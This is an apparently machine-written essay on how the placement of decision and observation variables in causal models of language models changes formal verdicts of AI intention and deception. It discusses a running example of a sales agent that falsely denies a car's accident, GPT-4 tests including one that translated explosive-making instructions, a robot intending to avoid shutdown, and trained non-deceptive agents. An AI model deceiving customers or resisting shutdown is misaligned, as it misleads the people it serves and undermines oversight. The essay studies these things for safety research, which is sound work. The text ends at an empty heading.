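# Where an AI agent's decisions and observations lie in a neural network, and how the choice affects verdicts of intention and deception

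## Decisions, observations and causal models of a neural network

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Companies deploy these models as agents that answer customers, write code or operate other software on someone's behalf, and some of what the agents write is false. To tell an agent's deceptions from its mistakes, researchers have proposed formal definitions of intention and deception. The definitions are based on a causal model, which is a set of variables with rules for how each depends on the others. One variable must represent the agent's decision, and others must represent its observations, meaning the information available to it when it decided.

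Locating a person's decision is rarely a problem. A seller who lies about a car decided to say a certain sentence, rather than each of its syllables. A neural network has no such obvious unit of decision. When a language model outputs a false statement, a modeller could treat the decision as the single word that makes the statement false, the whole answer containing it, the general rule of behaviour that the network learned in training, or a pattern of numbers that formed inside the network before the word appeared.

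### How a language model produces text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes text generation as a loop. The network takes the prompt and the output so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A separate routine, the sampler, draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The program appends that token to the text and runs the network again, until the sampler draws a special token that ends the output.

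The network processes text through a stack of layers. At each token position, each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, from the activations of the layer below at that position and earlier ones. A fixed linear map then turns the final activation into one score per vocabulary token, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the sum of the results (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*). Training sets the network's weights, which stay constant while the model generates text.

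Chatzi and colleagues call these models stateless because no memory carries over from one step of the loop to the next. In practice, programs store earlier activations to save time, but these could be recomputed from the text alone. So if a model has "already decided" something three sentences before the words appear, that can only mean that the text so far and the fixed weights together make those words likely.

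An episode is one interaction, from the first input to the last output. In a sales chat, it includes the dealer's instructions, every customer message, every reply, and any reasoning text the model generates before replying.

### Causal models and influence diagrams

A structural causal model has exogenous variables, which come from outside the model and carry all the randomness, and endogenous variables, each with an equation that fixes its value from other variables. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a system that recommends posts. The posts *D* influence the user's opinion *O*, and *D* and *O* together influence the clicks *U*. So *O* = *f*(*D*, ε), where ε is random, and *U* has an equation of the same kind. An intervention replaces one equation with another, often a constant. Setting *D* to "apolitical" replaces the rule that normally picks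 the posts but keeps the equations for opinion and clicks, so we can use the model to compute the opinions and clicks that would result.

An influence diagram adds types to the variables of a structural causal model. Chance variables describe the environment, utility variables measure what the agent is modelled as trying to maximise, and decision variables belong to the agent. Decision variables differ from the others in that the model specifies no equation for them (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022, *Discovering Agents*). The agent supplies the missing equation, its policy, which maps what it observes to what it does. Arrows into a decision, known as information links, show what information is available to the agent when it chooses. Inserting a policy turns the diagram back into an ordinary structural causal model, from which the modeller can compute the policy's expected utility.

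The arrows alone therefore determine which variables an agent observes and which it has to guess. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines the observable variables at a decision as the decision's parents in the diagram, and all other variables as latent. In its example, an AI weather reporter receives measurements and a question, and its answer is the decision. If the measurements don't include sunshine, sunshine is latent. It affects the measurements, so the reporter can infer something about it from them, but no arrow runs from sunshine to the answer.

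### A run of a language model as a causal model

Simmons (2025), in *Heads or Tails*, gives the plainest translation of a language model into these terms, in a note on what it takes for such a model to simulate a coin toss. Take a run of fixed length with *n* input tokens and *m* output tokens. The input tokens are exogenous, and so are *m* random numbers between 0 and 1, one for each output token. The output tokens are endogenous, and each has the equation

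$$w_i = \mathrm{Sample}\big(P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}),\ r_i\big),$$

where *P* is the network's probability distribution for the next token and *r*ᵢ is the random number for that step. With the input and the random numbers fixed, the entire output follows. Real outputs vary in length, so Simmons pads them: after a stop token, every later equation returns an empty token. He splits a conversation of several turns into single turns, with everything written earlier as the input to the next one. That convention has a consequence he does not dwell on. The model's own first answer, endogenous in the first turn, becomes an exogenous input in the second.

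The choice of sampler changes the answers to some questions about what a model would have written if its input had been different. Suppose the next token can be "red", "green" or "blue" with probabilities 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30, and the sampler lays these end to end on the interval from 0 to 1. A random number of 0.32 then gives "green". If we edit an earlier word and the probabilities become 0.35, 0.50 and 0.15, the same random number gives "red", although "green" has become more likely. Chatzi and colleagues, and independently Ravfogel and colleagues, use the Gumbel-max method instead, which adds a separate random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the largest total. With this method, a token that was "green" before the edit stays "green", because the probability of "green" grew by a larger factor (1.25) than that of "red" (1.17).

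Both samplers produce identical probabilities, so further sampling cannot distinguish them. They differ only in what they imply a particular run would have contained if something in it had been different. Ravfogel and colleagues concede that they chose their mechanism for precedent and simplicity, since the observed text cannot determine it. An experimenter can avoid the problem by drawing new random numbers after each edit and reporting only the change in probabilities. An experimenter can also record the noise and replay it after an edit, as *Gumbel Machine* (2026) does when it changes the target score in a prompt for generating student writing.

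The translation also works inside the network. Ravfogel and colleagues include in their causal model, next to each token, the vector of logits that the network computes before drawing it. The preceding text and the weights determine this vector, so it has no random number of its own. Every activation in every layer can also be a variable, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) work out in *Causal Abstraction* when a researcher can merge many of these small variables into one large one with a human-readable meaning. Intervening on the merged variable must have the same effect as the corresponding intervention on the network. To test this, a researcher runs the network on one input, replaces the relevant activations with their values from a second input, and checks whether the output changes as the simplified model predicts.

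This produces a causal model in which every variable apart from the inputs and the random numbers has a known equation. An influence diagram needs at least one variable without an equation, and the network has none, so the modeller has to choose a variable, remove its equation, and treat what the network actually computes there as the agent's policy.

### Where the decision and the observations can go

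The calculations below use one example. A language model works as a sales agent for a used-car dealer. According to the dealer's records, which are in the model's context, a certain car has been in an accident. A customer asks whether the car has ever been in an accident, and the model replies that it has not.

There are four candidate places for the decision, and each brings its own observations and its own treatment of the random numbers.

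| Place of the decision | In the car-sale case | What the agent observes | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single token | The word "not" in the reply | The records, the question and the earlier words of the reply | The one for that word |
| The whole answer | The full reply | The records and the question | Those for every word of the reply, bundled into one |
| The policy for the episode | The rule that leads from any records and any question to a reply | Nothing, since the choice precedes the episode | None; they enter when the rule runs |
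| An activation | A vector at some layer and position before the denial | The text up to that position, or activations in earlier layers | None; the text and the weights settle it |

Treating each token as a decision most closely matches how the network operates. It also fits a standard way of modelling agents that act repeatedly, as in the diagrams in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which have one decision per time step, with the current state as its observation. But a token's meaning changes with context. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) describes a text game in which option "2" means hiding from a bear in one scene and facing a lion in the next. If the agent picked "2" in the first scene, a token-level causal analysis raises the probability of "2" in the second, and so wrongly predicts that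 a cautious agent would act recklessly. The word "not" in the car-sale case raises the same problem, since it is part of a denial in "It has not had an accident" and part of an admission in "it has had not one accident but two".

Most formal work on language models treats the whole answer as the decision. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) model a chat in which GPT-4 is instructed to get the user to say "banana". The prompt is the observation, the complete message is the decision, the user's response is a chance variable, and utility depends on whether the user says the word. Pona and colleagues also take the whole token sequence as the action, but add a variable for what it means in its context, so that "no accidents" and "clean history" can count as the same act. Someone has to choose how many categories of meaning to use, and Pona and colleagues warn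 that too few lose important differences and too many make the result hard to interpret.

At the level of the episode, the decision is a policy. Everitt and colleagues note that a diagram with a single decision can model the choice of a policy for a multi-step process, and Ward and colleagues define intention only for the single-decision case. If the records could show only "accident" or "no accident", and the replies could only admit or deny an accident, there would be four deterministic policies: report the records correctly, always deny, always admit, or always state the opposite of the records.

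It is less clear whether the trained model or its training process makes the decision. Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent if it would adapt its policy when its actions affected the world differently. By this test, the training process of a reinforcement learning system (one that learns from rewards) is an agent, but the trained policy generally is not, because it stops adapting when training ends. Ward and colleagues in effect reply that GPT-4 does adapt after training, because its output changes when the prompt describes a change in the world. I think this disagreement is the main issue for anyone who wants to attribute the decision to the deployed model rather than to the training process.

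The case for locating a decision in an activation starts from timing. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b move through a small maze drawn in text, reasoning before each move. At many points in the reasoning, they forced an immediate choice among the four directions and recorded which was most probable. The most probable direction stopped changing at a median of 49% of the way through the reasoning. In 753 moves the text also announced a choice, and in 99.87% of these the most probable direction had settled before the announcement, by a median of 523 tokens. The move was therefore largely fixed well before the text named it. However, the forced choices measure output probabilities, which show when the move settled but not in which layer. Editing activations during the reasoning gave only limited control over the move, whereas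 transplanting reasoning text from another decision also transferred that decision's move.

An agent's observations can be located in the text it receives or in the network's activations. If observations are text, the sales agent observes the accident entry whenever the records are in its context. If they are activations, the agent observes the entry only when the activations encode it. In the maze, the prompt contained the full map and the agent's position at every move, so on the textual reading the agent always observed its exact position. Okcu and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a quantity from activations, and tested them on held-out maze states. Before the reasoning began, the probes recovered whether the agent held the key every time, but they recovered its exact cell only 34.8% of the time, though they came within one step in 95.5% of cases. A weak result may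 reflect the probe more than the network, and even a strong result doesn't show that the network uses the information.

On either reading the accident itself remains latent. What reaches the sales agent is a record of it, and records can be wrong.

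## The formal definitions of intention and deception, and the decision they assume

An influence diagram shows everything that a decision affects, but the agent may care about few of those effects. When the sales agent denies the accident, the customer may buy the car, skip an inspection and tell a friend about the bargain. A definition of intention has to separate the effects that gave the agent a reason to deny the accident from those that merely followed. The two main definitions use the same thought experiment, in which an effect would happen whatever the agent did. If the agent would then have no reason to prefer its decision, it intended that effect.

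### Intention to influence a variable

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, model an agent with a single action variable. The agent assigns probabilities to the situations it might be in and a utility to every complete outcome. To assess an action *a*, the modeller also picks a reference set, REF(*a*), of alternatives with which to compare it. The agent intends to influence a set of variables **O** if some set **O′** that contains **O** satisfies

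$$\mathbb{E}\big[u(a)\big] \;\le\; \max_{a' \in \mathrm{REF}(a)} \mathbb{E}\big[u(a';\, \mathbf{O}'_a)\big]$$

and no smaller part of **O′** does. The left side is the expected utility of *a*. The right side is the expected utility of the best alternative when the variables in **O′** still take the values that *a* would have given them. So **O′** is a smallest set of effects whose guarantee would remove the agent's reason to prefer *a*.

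One of their examples is a man who can take one of two jobs or none. Either job pays $1,000, which is worth 5 to him. The first job would also impress his girlfriend (worth 3), the second would please his parents (worth 2), and working at all lowers his total by 1. He takes the first job, for a total of 7. Suppose the reference set contains only staying unemployed, which is worth 0. If he were going to get the money anyway, unemployment would be worth 5. If his girlfriend were going to admire him anyway, it would be worth 3. Neither reaches 7, but together they make 8, so he intends both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend. The definition allows a larger set **O′** because an agent can have several reasons, none of them enough alone. Now suppose everyone expected him to take the second job, and the reference set contains only that. It is worth 6, or 9 if his girlfriend were going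 to admire him anyway. He then intends only to impress her, because both jobs pay the same.

The man's choice and preferences are the same in both cases, and only the modeller's comparison has changed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this. They suggest filling the reference set with the default action, or with what society regards as the moral choice, and they expect people to disagree about the right model. For the sales agent, the choice of decision variable limits what the reference set can contain. The set can include an admission or a refusal to comment if the decision is the whole answer. If the decision is the single word "not", the set contains only other words that could have come next, and hardly any of them amounts to a refusal to comment.

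The verdict also depends on which outcomes have their own variables. In a variant of the trolley problem, an agent diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop, where it hits one man and stops before it reaches five others. If the model has one variable for the hit and another for the man's death, the agent intends the hit but not the death. If the model has a variable only for the death, and the death stops the trolley, the agent intends the death. In another example, a student studies because she values both good grades and the job they will bring. Each is worth 10 to her, and studying is worth −1. Guaranteeing the grades also guarantees the job, so the grades alone form the smallest sufficient set, and the student does not count as intending to get the job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner avoid this result by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment she gets from good grades. Accomplishment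 and the job then form a smallest sufficient set, so she intends the job too.

An agent can intend to influence a variable without intending the value it ends up taking. A doctor who performs a risky operation on a cancer patient intends to influence whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies, the doctor didn't intend that. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore also define intending to bring about a particular outcome. The agent must intend to influence the variable and consider the outcome possible, and no other possible outcome of that variable may have a higher expected utility.

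### Intention to cause an outcome

Ward and colleagues define intention over outcomes directly. In their version the agent chooses a policy π, and the verdict applies to a particular setting, meaning one assignment of values to all the exogenous variables. The agent intentionally causes the value that a variable *O* takes in setting *e* if three things exist: a set of variables **Y** that contains *O*, a set of settings for each variable in **Y** (with *e* among those for *O*), and an alternative policy π̂ in the reference set, such that

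$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{U} U\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\Big[\sum_{U} U_{\mathbf{Y}_{\pi}\mid \mathbf{W}}\Big].$$

**W** is the collection of the sets of settings. The left side is the expected total utility of the policy the agent follows. The right side is the expected total utility of the alternative when, only in the settings in **W**, the variables in **Y** take the values that π would have given them. **Y** and the sets in **W** must be minimal, meaning that removing any variable or setting would make the inequality false.

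Ward and colleagues illustrate side effects with Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance and also destroys Alice's car. They give no numbers, so suppose that the payout is worth 10 to Bob, losing the garage is worth −4, and he doesn't care about the car. Burning the garage is then worth 6, and leaving it alone is worth 0. If the car were going to burn anyway, leaving the garage alone would still be worth 0, so the car's destruction does not explain what Bob did. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, leaving the garage alone would be worth 10, which is more than 6, so Bob intends the payout. Guaranteeing both the payout and the car's destruction also gives 10, but that pair is not minimal, so Bob does not intend the car's destruction.

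The calculation also covers means to an end. If the model has a separate variable for the garage's destruction, guaranteeing the destruction gives Bob the payout minus the loss, 10 − 4 = 6, even if he doesn't light a match. This equals the value of burning the garage, so Bob intends the destruction as well. Ward and colleagues make the same point with a coffee-fetching robot, which intends to get the beans, run the machine and avoid being switched off.

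The definition uses sets of settings to exclude luck. Suppose there is a 20% chance that lightning will burn the garage that night whatever Bob does. Leaving the garage alone is then worth 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. Guaranteeing the payout on nights without lightning raises this to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2, which is more than the 6 Bob gets by lighting the fire. Guaranteeing it only on nights with lightning leaves the value at 1.2, because the insurer pays on those nights anyway. So on a night with lightning, Bob does not intentionally cause the payout, even though he lit the fire and wanted the money.

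Ward and colleagues object to this treatment of settings in the earlier definition of bringing about an outcome. They imagine a video recommender that earns utility when a user watches. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which earns the recommender the most utility, but its recommendations don't affect how likely this is. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the recommender intends the user to "watch" only when the user falls asleep, because that is the best possible outcome. So it intends something it cannot influence, and does not intend the ordinary viewing that explains its choice of videos. Under the 2024 definition, it intends the ordinary viewing but not the "watching" while the user is asleep.

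Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner anticipated part of this problem. They wrote that their definition suits actions with nearly certain results, and that someone who buys a lottery ticket "hopes" to win the top prize rather than intends to. They also suggested counting all reasonably good outcomes, which would include ordinary viewing again but would not exclude the sleeping user. Ward and colleagues raise no such objection to intention to influence. They prove that an agent who intends to influence a variable also intentionally causes at least one of its outcomes in some setting. They still require a smallest set, so the student who studies for grades and a job still does not intend to get the job unless the modeller adds a variable.

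### Reading intention from behaviour

The inequality requires the agent's utility and the causal model that the agent itself uses, and nobody can simply look these up in a language model. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural definition. They represent the system as a map Γ, which gives the policy that the system would adopt in each version of the environment. If the system adopts π in the original environment ℳ, it behaviourally intends to cause the outcomes of **Y** in the settings **W** when

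$$\Gamma(\mathcal{M}) \neq \Gamma(\mathcal{M}_{\mathbf{Y}_{\pi}\mid \mathbf{W}}),$$

again with **Y** and **W** minimal. In other words, the system changes its policy once the outcome is guaranteed. The definition does not mention utility or a reference set.

Ward and colleagues apply their definition of intention to published experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. In the usual training levels, the coin is always at the right-hand end. When experimenters placed a coin directly in front of an agent trained this way, it carried on to the end of the level, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in varied places did change course, so they conclude that it did. They admit that nobody can check every smallest set of variables in practice. The first agent's behaviour shows only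 that the coin was not a sufficient reason on its own.

The two versions of intention agree under two conditions. The system must be robustly optimal, meaning that it adopts a policy with the highest expected utility in every altered environment. It must also depart from an alternative policy only when it gains strictly more by doing so. Suppose the system switches from π to π̂ once an outcome is guaranteed. Guaranteeing what π would have produced anyway does not change the value of π, so if the system is optimal, π̂ must do at least as well as π in the altered environment, which is the inequality in the first version. Conversely, if π̂ does strictly better there, an optimal system has to switch. If the two policies tie, an optimal system could stay with π, but the condition about strict gains excludes that case. The argument also needs π̂ to belong to the reference set, which Ward and colleagues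 do not list as a condition, so the two versions can still disagree when that set is narrow.

Optimality is a strong assumption to make about a language model. Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 comes close because it adapts to prompts across many kinds of task, but later evidence is less favourable. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested a language model agent in a grid world. The agent coped with instrumental goals and with changes that left the task equally difficult, but it also reacted to goal-like cues that were irrelevant to the task. If an irrelevant cue changes an agent's behaviour, the behavioural definition can ascribe to the agent an intention it never had. The study also warns that an agent may fail consistently because it lacks skill, not because it lacks a goal. Such an agent might not adapt when an outcome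 is guaranteed, and the test would then miss a real intention.

### One decision, and what lies downstream of it

Ward and colleagues also prove a criterion for intention that uses only the diagram. An agent can intentionally cause an outcome of *O* only if a directed path runs from the decision through *O* to a utility variable. Such a path does not guarantee intention, but for any diagram that has one, some choice of equations and probabilities makes the agent intend the outcome.

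Which variables lie on such a path depends on where the modeller puts the decision. No path runs from the sales agent's reply to the accident record, so the agent cannot intend the record's contents. If the decision is an activation, the words of the denial come after it, and the agent can intend them as a means to a sale. If the decision is the whole answer, the words are the decision itself, and the criterion does not apply to them. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use a separate test for whether an agent meant to do what it did, which requires the action to have had at least as much expected utility as every other available action.

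The 2024 definition allows only one decision variable. Ward and colleagues say that this is enough to model supervised learning and choosing a policy in a multi-step process, and they leave models with several decision variables to future work. Anyone who applies the definition to a system that acts repeatedly must therefore choose what to treat as its single decision. Ward and colleagues choose the policy for reinforcement learning agents and the whole message for GPT-4.

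These choices differ in what they commit the agent to. Ward and colleagues adopt a list of requirements from Hal Ashton, who proposed definitions of intention for algorithms in a legal context. One is that an agent can intend the results of its future actions only if it has committed itself to those actions. If the decision is a policy, the agent is committed automatically, because the policy fixes every later action. The definition doesn't address commitment to later messages when the decision is a single message.

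The inequality becomes ambiguous when there is more than one decision. Suppose the customer follows up the denial by asking about repairs, and the agent denies those too. An alternative to the agent's conduct could change only the first reply or both replies, and these alternatives may have quite different utilities. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) adapts Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition to games with several decisions by comparing each decision with its alternatives while holding the policies for the others fixed. This gives each decision its own verdict, but the modeller still has to specify what the decisions are. Because it adapts the definition of bringing about an outcome, the objection about the sleeping user also applies to it. In a footnote, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner mention agents who carry out sequences of actions according to a strategy, and they consider this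 extra generality harmless. That seems right if the whole strategy is treated as the action, but it offers no way to assess one action within the sequence.

No one appears to have since extended the 2024 definition to several decisions, though this is hard to confirm. In *Subjective Causality*, Halpern and Piermont (2024) study how a decision-maker's preferences among interventions could reveal the causal model it uses, which the first version of Ward and colleagues' definition needs. They treat only one-step decisions and leave sequences of decisions as an open problem.

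A separate line of work started from sequences of decisions. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) scores an agent at each state of a process by how close its policy is to the best policy for reaching some target from there. A high score counts as evidence of intention and a low one as evidence against it. A second definition gives a score for a whole run. This avoids having to choose a single decision, but the score alone does not separate aims from side effects. Bob's fire is also a very effective way to destroy Alice's car, so he would score highly for that target too. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), which develops this approach, describes consensus on a formal definition of intention as an open problem and cites the standard textbook on multiagent systems, which called the attempt "the road to hell".

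### The GPT-4 demonstrations

Ward and colleagues tried out the behavioural definition on GPT-4, a model from 2023. They gave the model a prompt, edited the prompt so that some outcome was already guaranteed, and checked whether the meaning of the reply changed.

| Scenario | Reply to the original prompt | What the edit added | Reply after the edit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user fears a heart attack and asks about chewing aspirin | Call the emergency number, do not self-treat | An ambulance is already on the way | Chew an aspirin, unless allergic | GPT-4 intended the user to seek medical help |
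| The instructions are to make the user say "banana" | A hint about a long yellow fruit | The user mentions a banana | Agreement that a banana is a good choice | GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" |
| The same instructions | The same hint | The user mentions an apple | Another hint about a banana | GPT-4 did not intend the user to say "apple" |
| A user asks for a translation of French instructions for making an explosive | The translation | The user already knows how to make it | A refusal | GPT-4 intended the user to learn how to make it |

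Ward and colleagues do not accept the last verdict as it stands and offer two readings. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the French text was about until the edit named the explosive. In that case it resembles a man in an old philosophical example who sets out to kill his uncle and on the way accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. The man does not intend to kill the pedestrian, because in his model of the world they are different people. Likewise, GPT-4 would not have intended to teach anyone to make explosives. Alternatively, GPT-4 understood the text all along, and the edit changed the balance between its trained tendencies to be helpful and to avoid harm. In that case it may have intended to instruct the user. One changed reply is not enough to show which reading is correct.

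I think the trouble lies in how the experimenters fixed the outcomes, which affects the other cases too. In their diagram of a chat, every outcome comes after the message, so fixing an outcome should mean changing something after the message. But the experimenters could only edit the prompt, which comes before the message. This may be harmless in the ambulance case, since the new sentence mostly tells GPT-4 that help is coming. In the translation case, the sentence that guaranteed the outcome also told GPT-4 what the text was about. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes the related problem that context easily changes what a language model appears to believe, and that models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. An experimenter who edits the scenario may therefore be unable to tell whether the model's beliefs, role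 or incentives have changed.

The ambulance case also leaves unclear what GPT-4 intended. Ward and colleagues describe the intended outcome once as the ambulance being on its way and once as the user seeking medical attention. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024), which uses the definition to benchmark the consistency of models' intentions, describes it as the user calling an ambulance. If a neighbour makes the call, an ambulance is on its way but the user has called nobody. The edit does not specify who called, so the test cannot distinguish these outcomes.

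In another demonstration, Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and asked it to write out its reasoning. GPT-4 first steered the user towards "monkey". Once the user had said it, GPT-4's next message tried to get the user to say "banana". Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended the intermediate step. But the evidence is a later message in the same conversation rather than a second answer to the same question, so the demonstration involves two decisions, and their diagram includes only one.

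They treated the whole message as the decision and never repeated a case using a single word or a rule for the whole conversation instead, to see whether the verdict changed. They also wrote that it is unclear how far the terms "agent" and "policy" apply to language models.

### Deception and belief

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates a definition of deception that builds on this idea of intention and comes from earlier work by Ward and others. A sender deceives a receiver about a proposition φ if the sender intentionally causes the receiver's decision, the receiver has a false belief about φ, and the sender does not believe φ.

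Under this definition, an agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that φ is false. To apply this, the modeller imagines an extra information link into the agent's decision. A customer who buys the car after the denial believes that it has had no accident if she would also have bought it after seeing proof of a clean history, but not after seeing proof of an accident.

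Sahbane and colleagues analyse a war game in which a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. The signaller knows its type and either defends or retreats. An opponent, which wants to attack only a weak signaller, sees this move and decides whether to attack. The signaller gains 2 if the opponent does not attack, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. In equilibrium the signaller always defends, and the opponent attacks only if it sees a retreat.

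Always defending is worth 2 + 0.9 = 2.9 on average. The honest policy, defending when strong and retreating when weak, is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, because the opponent attacks after a retreat. If the opponent would hold off anyway, the honest policy would be worth 3, more than always defending, so the signaller intends the opponent to hold off. With the 2024 definition's minimal sets of settings, this intention exists only when the signaller is weak, since a strong signaller defends under both policies. The opponent falsely believes that a weak signaller is strong, because it holds off as it would on seeing proof of strength, and would attack on seeing proof of weakness.

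The remaining condition is that the signaller does not believe it is strong. Sahbane and colleagues write that the signaller does not believe it is weak, which looks like a slip, but both statements are true under this account of belief. The signaller defends regardless of what it observes, so its behaviour does not respond to its type, and it has no belief about its type. The condition therefore covers both a sender who knows that φ is false and one whose behaviour does not depend on whether φ is true.

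This means that the beliefs we attribute to the sales agent depend on which of its decisions the model includes. If its reply is the only decision, and it denies accidents whatever the records show, it has no belief about the accident. If it also fills in an internal form correctly, and the form is included in the decision, its behaviour responds to the accident, and it believes that the accident happened. An agent that always passes on what the records show believes that the car has had no accident if the records wrongly show a clean history, so its false answer is a mistake rather than a deception.

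The verdict also depends on which of the receiver's decisions the model includes. Suppose the customer needs a car today and would buy this one whether or not it had been in an accident. If her only decision is whether to buy, she has no belief about the accident under this definition, so the agent has not deceived her, although she would say that it had. If the model also includes her decision whether to pay for an inspection, and the agent's denial leads her to skip it, she has a false belief. Whether the agent deceived her then depends on whether it intended her to skip the inspection.

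An earlier paper, *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022), defines an incentive to deceive without using belief or intention. The incentive depends on how the receiver's behaviour would change if the receiver observed the truth. The framework has no single-decision restriction, because a policy covers all of an agent's decisions and influence on any one of the receiver's decisions is enough. However, it can attribute an incentive to deceive to an agent that gains nothing from deceiving. In one of the paper's examples, an AI guards a vault and earns reward only for accurate predictions about a diamond, which it gives in coordinates too precise for its human operator to understand. The operator's guesses suffer, so the AI counts as having an incentive to deceive, although it gains nothing from the operator's confusion. The later definition does not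 count this as deception, because no path runs from the operator's decision to the AI's utility, so the AI cannot intend to influence that decision.

Sahbane and colleagues used the later definition to train agents that do not deceive. Their check goes through every setting of a game and rejects a policy if it deceives in any of them. By this standard, a sales agent that lies about one car in a thousand has a deceptive policy. In the war game, both this check and an alternative method, which removes the sender's influence on the receiver during training, produced an honest agent. In a second game, where the sender could earn utility only by influencing the receiver's bet, the alternative method left the agent with nothing to learn, while the check led it to the best honest policy. Both games had a single time step, and Sahbane and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept.

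Recent experiments on language models support keeping the condition about intention separate from the false statement. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) tested two families of open-weight models in guessing games and simulated stock trading. Some behaviour that looked deceptive arose without the mechanism that would have made it deceptive. Other interventions showed that what the receiver knows can causally affect a model's preference for a deceptive answer. The definition requires this kind of dependence, since a sender who intends to influence the receiver's decision has less reason to lie to someone who already knows the truth. Shkolnikov adds that even evidence for such a mechanism would not establish that the model is the agent behind the deception.

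## How adding, merging or omitting variables changes what counts as a decision or observation

Formal definitions of intention and deception take the decisions in a diagram as given. Kenton and colleagues propose an experiment for finding them, in which a variable counts as a decision if the rule that produces it would be different if its consequences were different. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would set another price if its customers cared more about cost, so the price is a decision. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not be larger if the pipe were wider, so its size is not a decision. Ward and colleagues and Sahbane and colleagues both build on this notion of agency, so any weakness in it carries over to their verdicts.

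### The test, with a mouse and some cheese

The test pairs every variable in the model with a mechanism variable, which sets how that variable depends on its direct causes. In Kenton and colleagues' example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right (*D*). The floor is icy, so its new position (*X*) matches its choice with probability 0.75 and is the opposite square otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse's utility (*U*) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 otherwise. The mechanism of *X* is the slipperiness of the ice, that of *U* is the distribution of the cheese, and that of *D* is the mouse's rule for choosing.

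Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30, so the mouse goes right. The experimenter now changes one mechanism at a time and checks whether the mouse's rule changes. If the cheese is on the right with probability 0.1, going right succeeds only 30% of the time, and a mouse that knows this goes left. If the cheese is still on the right with probability 0.9 but worse ice makes the mouse's position match its choice only 25% of the time, going right again succeeds 30% of the time, and the mouse goes left. The experimenter therefore draws arrows from the mechanisms of *U* and *X* to the mechanism of *D*.

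These arrows do not yet separate what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it, so the experimenter cuts connections. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops reacting to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means. Nothing in the model depends on *U*, so there is no such connection to cut, and the arrow from the cheese distribution remains. The experimenter also cuts the effects of *D* itself. If the mouse slides to the right whichever way it sets off, it has no reason to change its rule when the cheese moves, and that arrow disappears.

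Kenton and colleagues call an arrow from one variable's mechanism to another's terminal if it remains when the first variable loses its effects but disappears when the second loses its effects. The first variable is then a utility and the second a decision. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

The mouse can react to a change only if it finds out about it. Kenton and colleagues suggest thinking of many repeated trials. A change to a mechanism applies to every trial, so the mouse can learn about it. A change made in one trial after the learning has settled is an ordinary intervention and leaves the mouse's rule as it was. For the sales agent, the mechanism would change if all customers started to check a car's history before buying, whereas one customer checking is an event in a single conversation.

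### What the correctness theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the test recovers the true diagram, with the right decisions, utilities and agents, under five assumptions:

- Every agent chooses optimally, whatever the experimenter does to the mechanisms.
- An agent breaks ties between equally good rules in a fixed order, so it never switches without a reason.
- The experimenter can set each mechanism to any deterministic rule.
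- Only decisions have mechanisms that receive terminal arrows.
- Each agent's decisions and utilities form a connected group of their own, containing at least one of each.

The fourth assumption rules out false positives by stipulation. Without it, the test still finds real decisions under milder conditions, but it may also label other variables as decisions. The fifth assumption fails when two agents want the same thing. Kenton and colleagues give the case of a robot that helps a human whose preferences it has to infer from the human's choices. Because both gain from the same utility, the test assigns all the decisions to a single agent. For the same reason, it could treat a dealer who writes the instructions and a model trained to earn that dealer money as one agent. The test then couldn't identify which of them deceived the customer.

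The test also becomes impractical as variables are added, because it compares them in pairs. Zachary Kenton estimated, in the discussion under the Kenton and colleagues forum summary, that the work grows with the square of the number of variables. A reply of 500 tokens would need about 250,000 comparisons, even with no activations included. He suggested merging variables when there are too many comparisons to run. He had no results on what merging does, but he expected it not to affect whether the test finds any agent. He did not expect it to preserve the number of agents or which variables count as decisions and utilities.

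### Leaving a variable out

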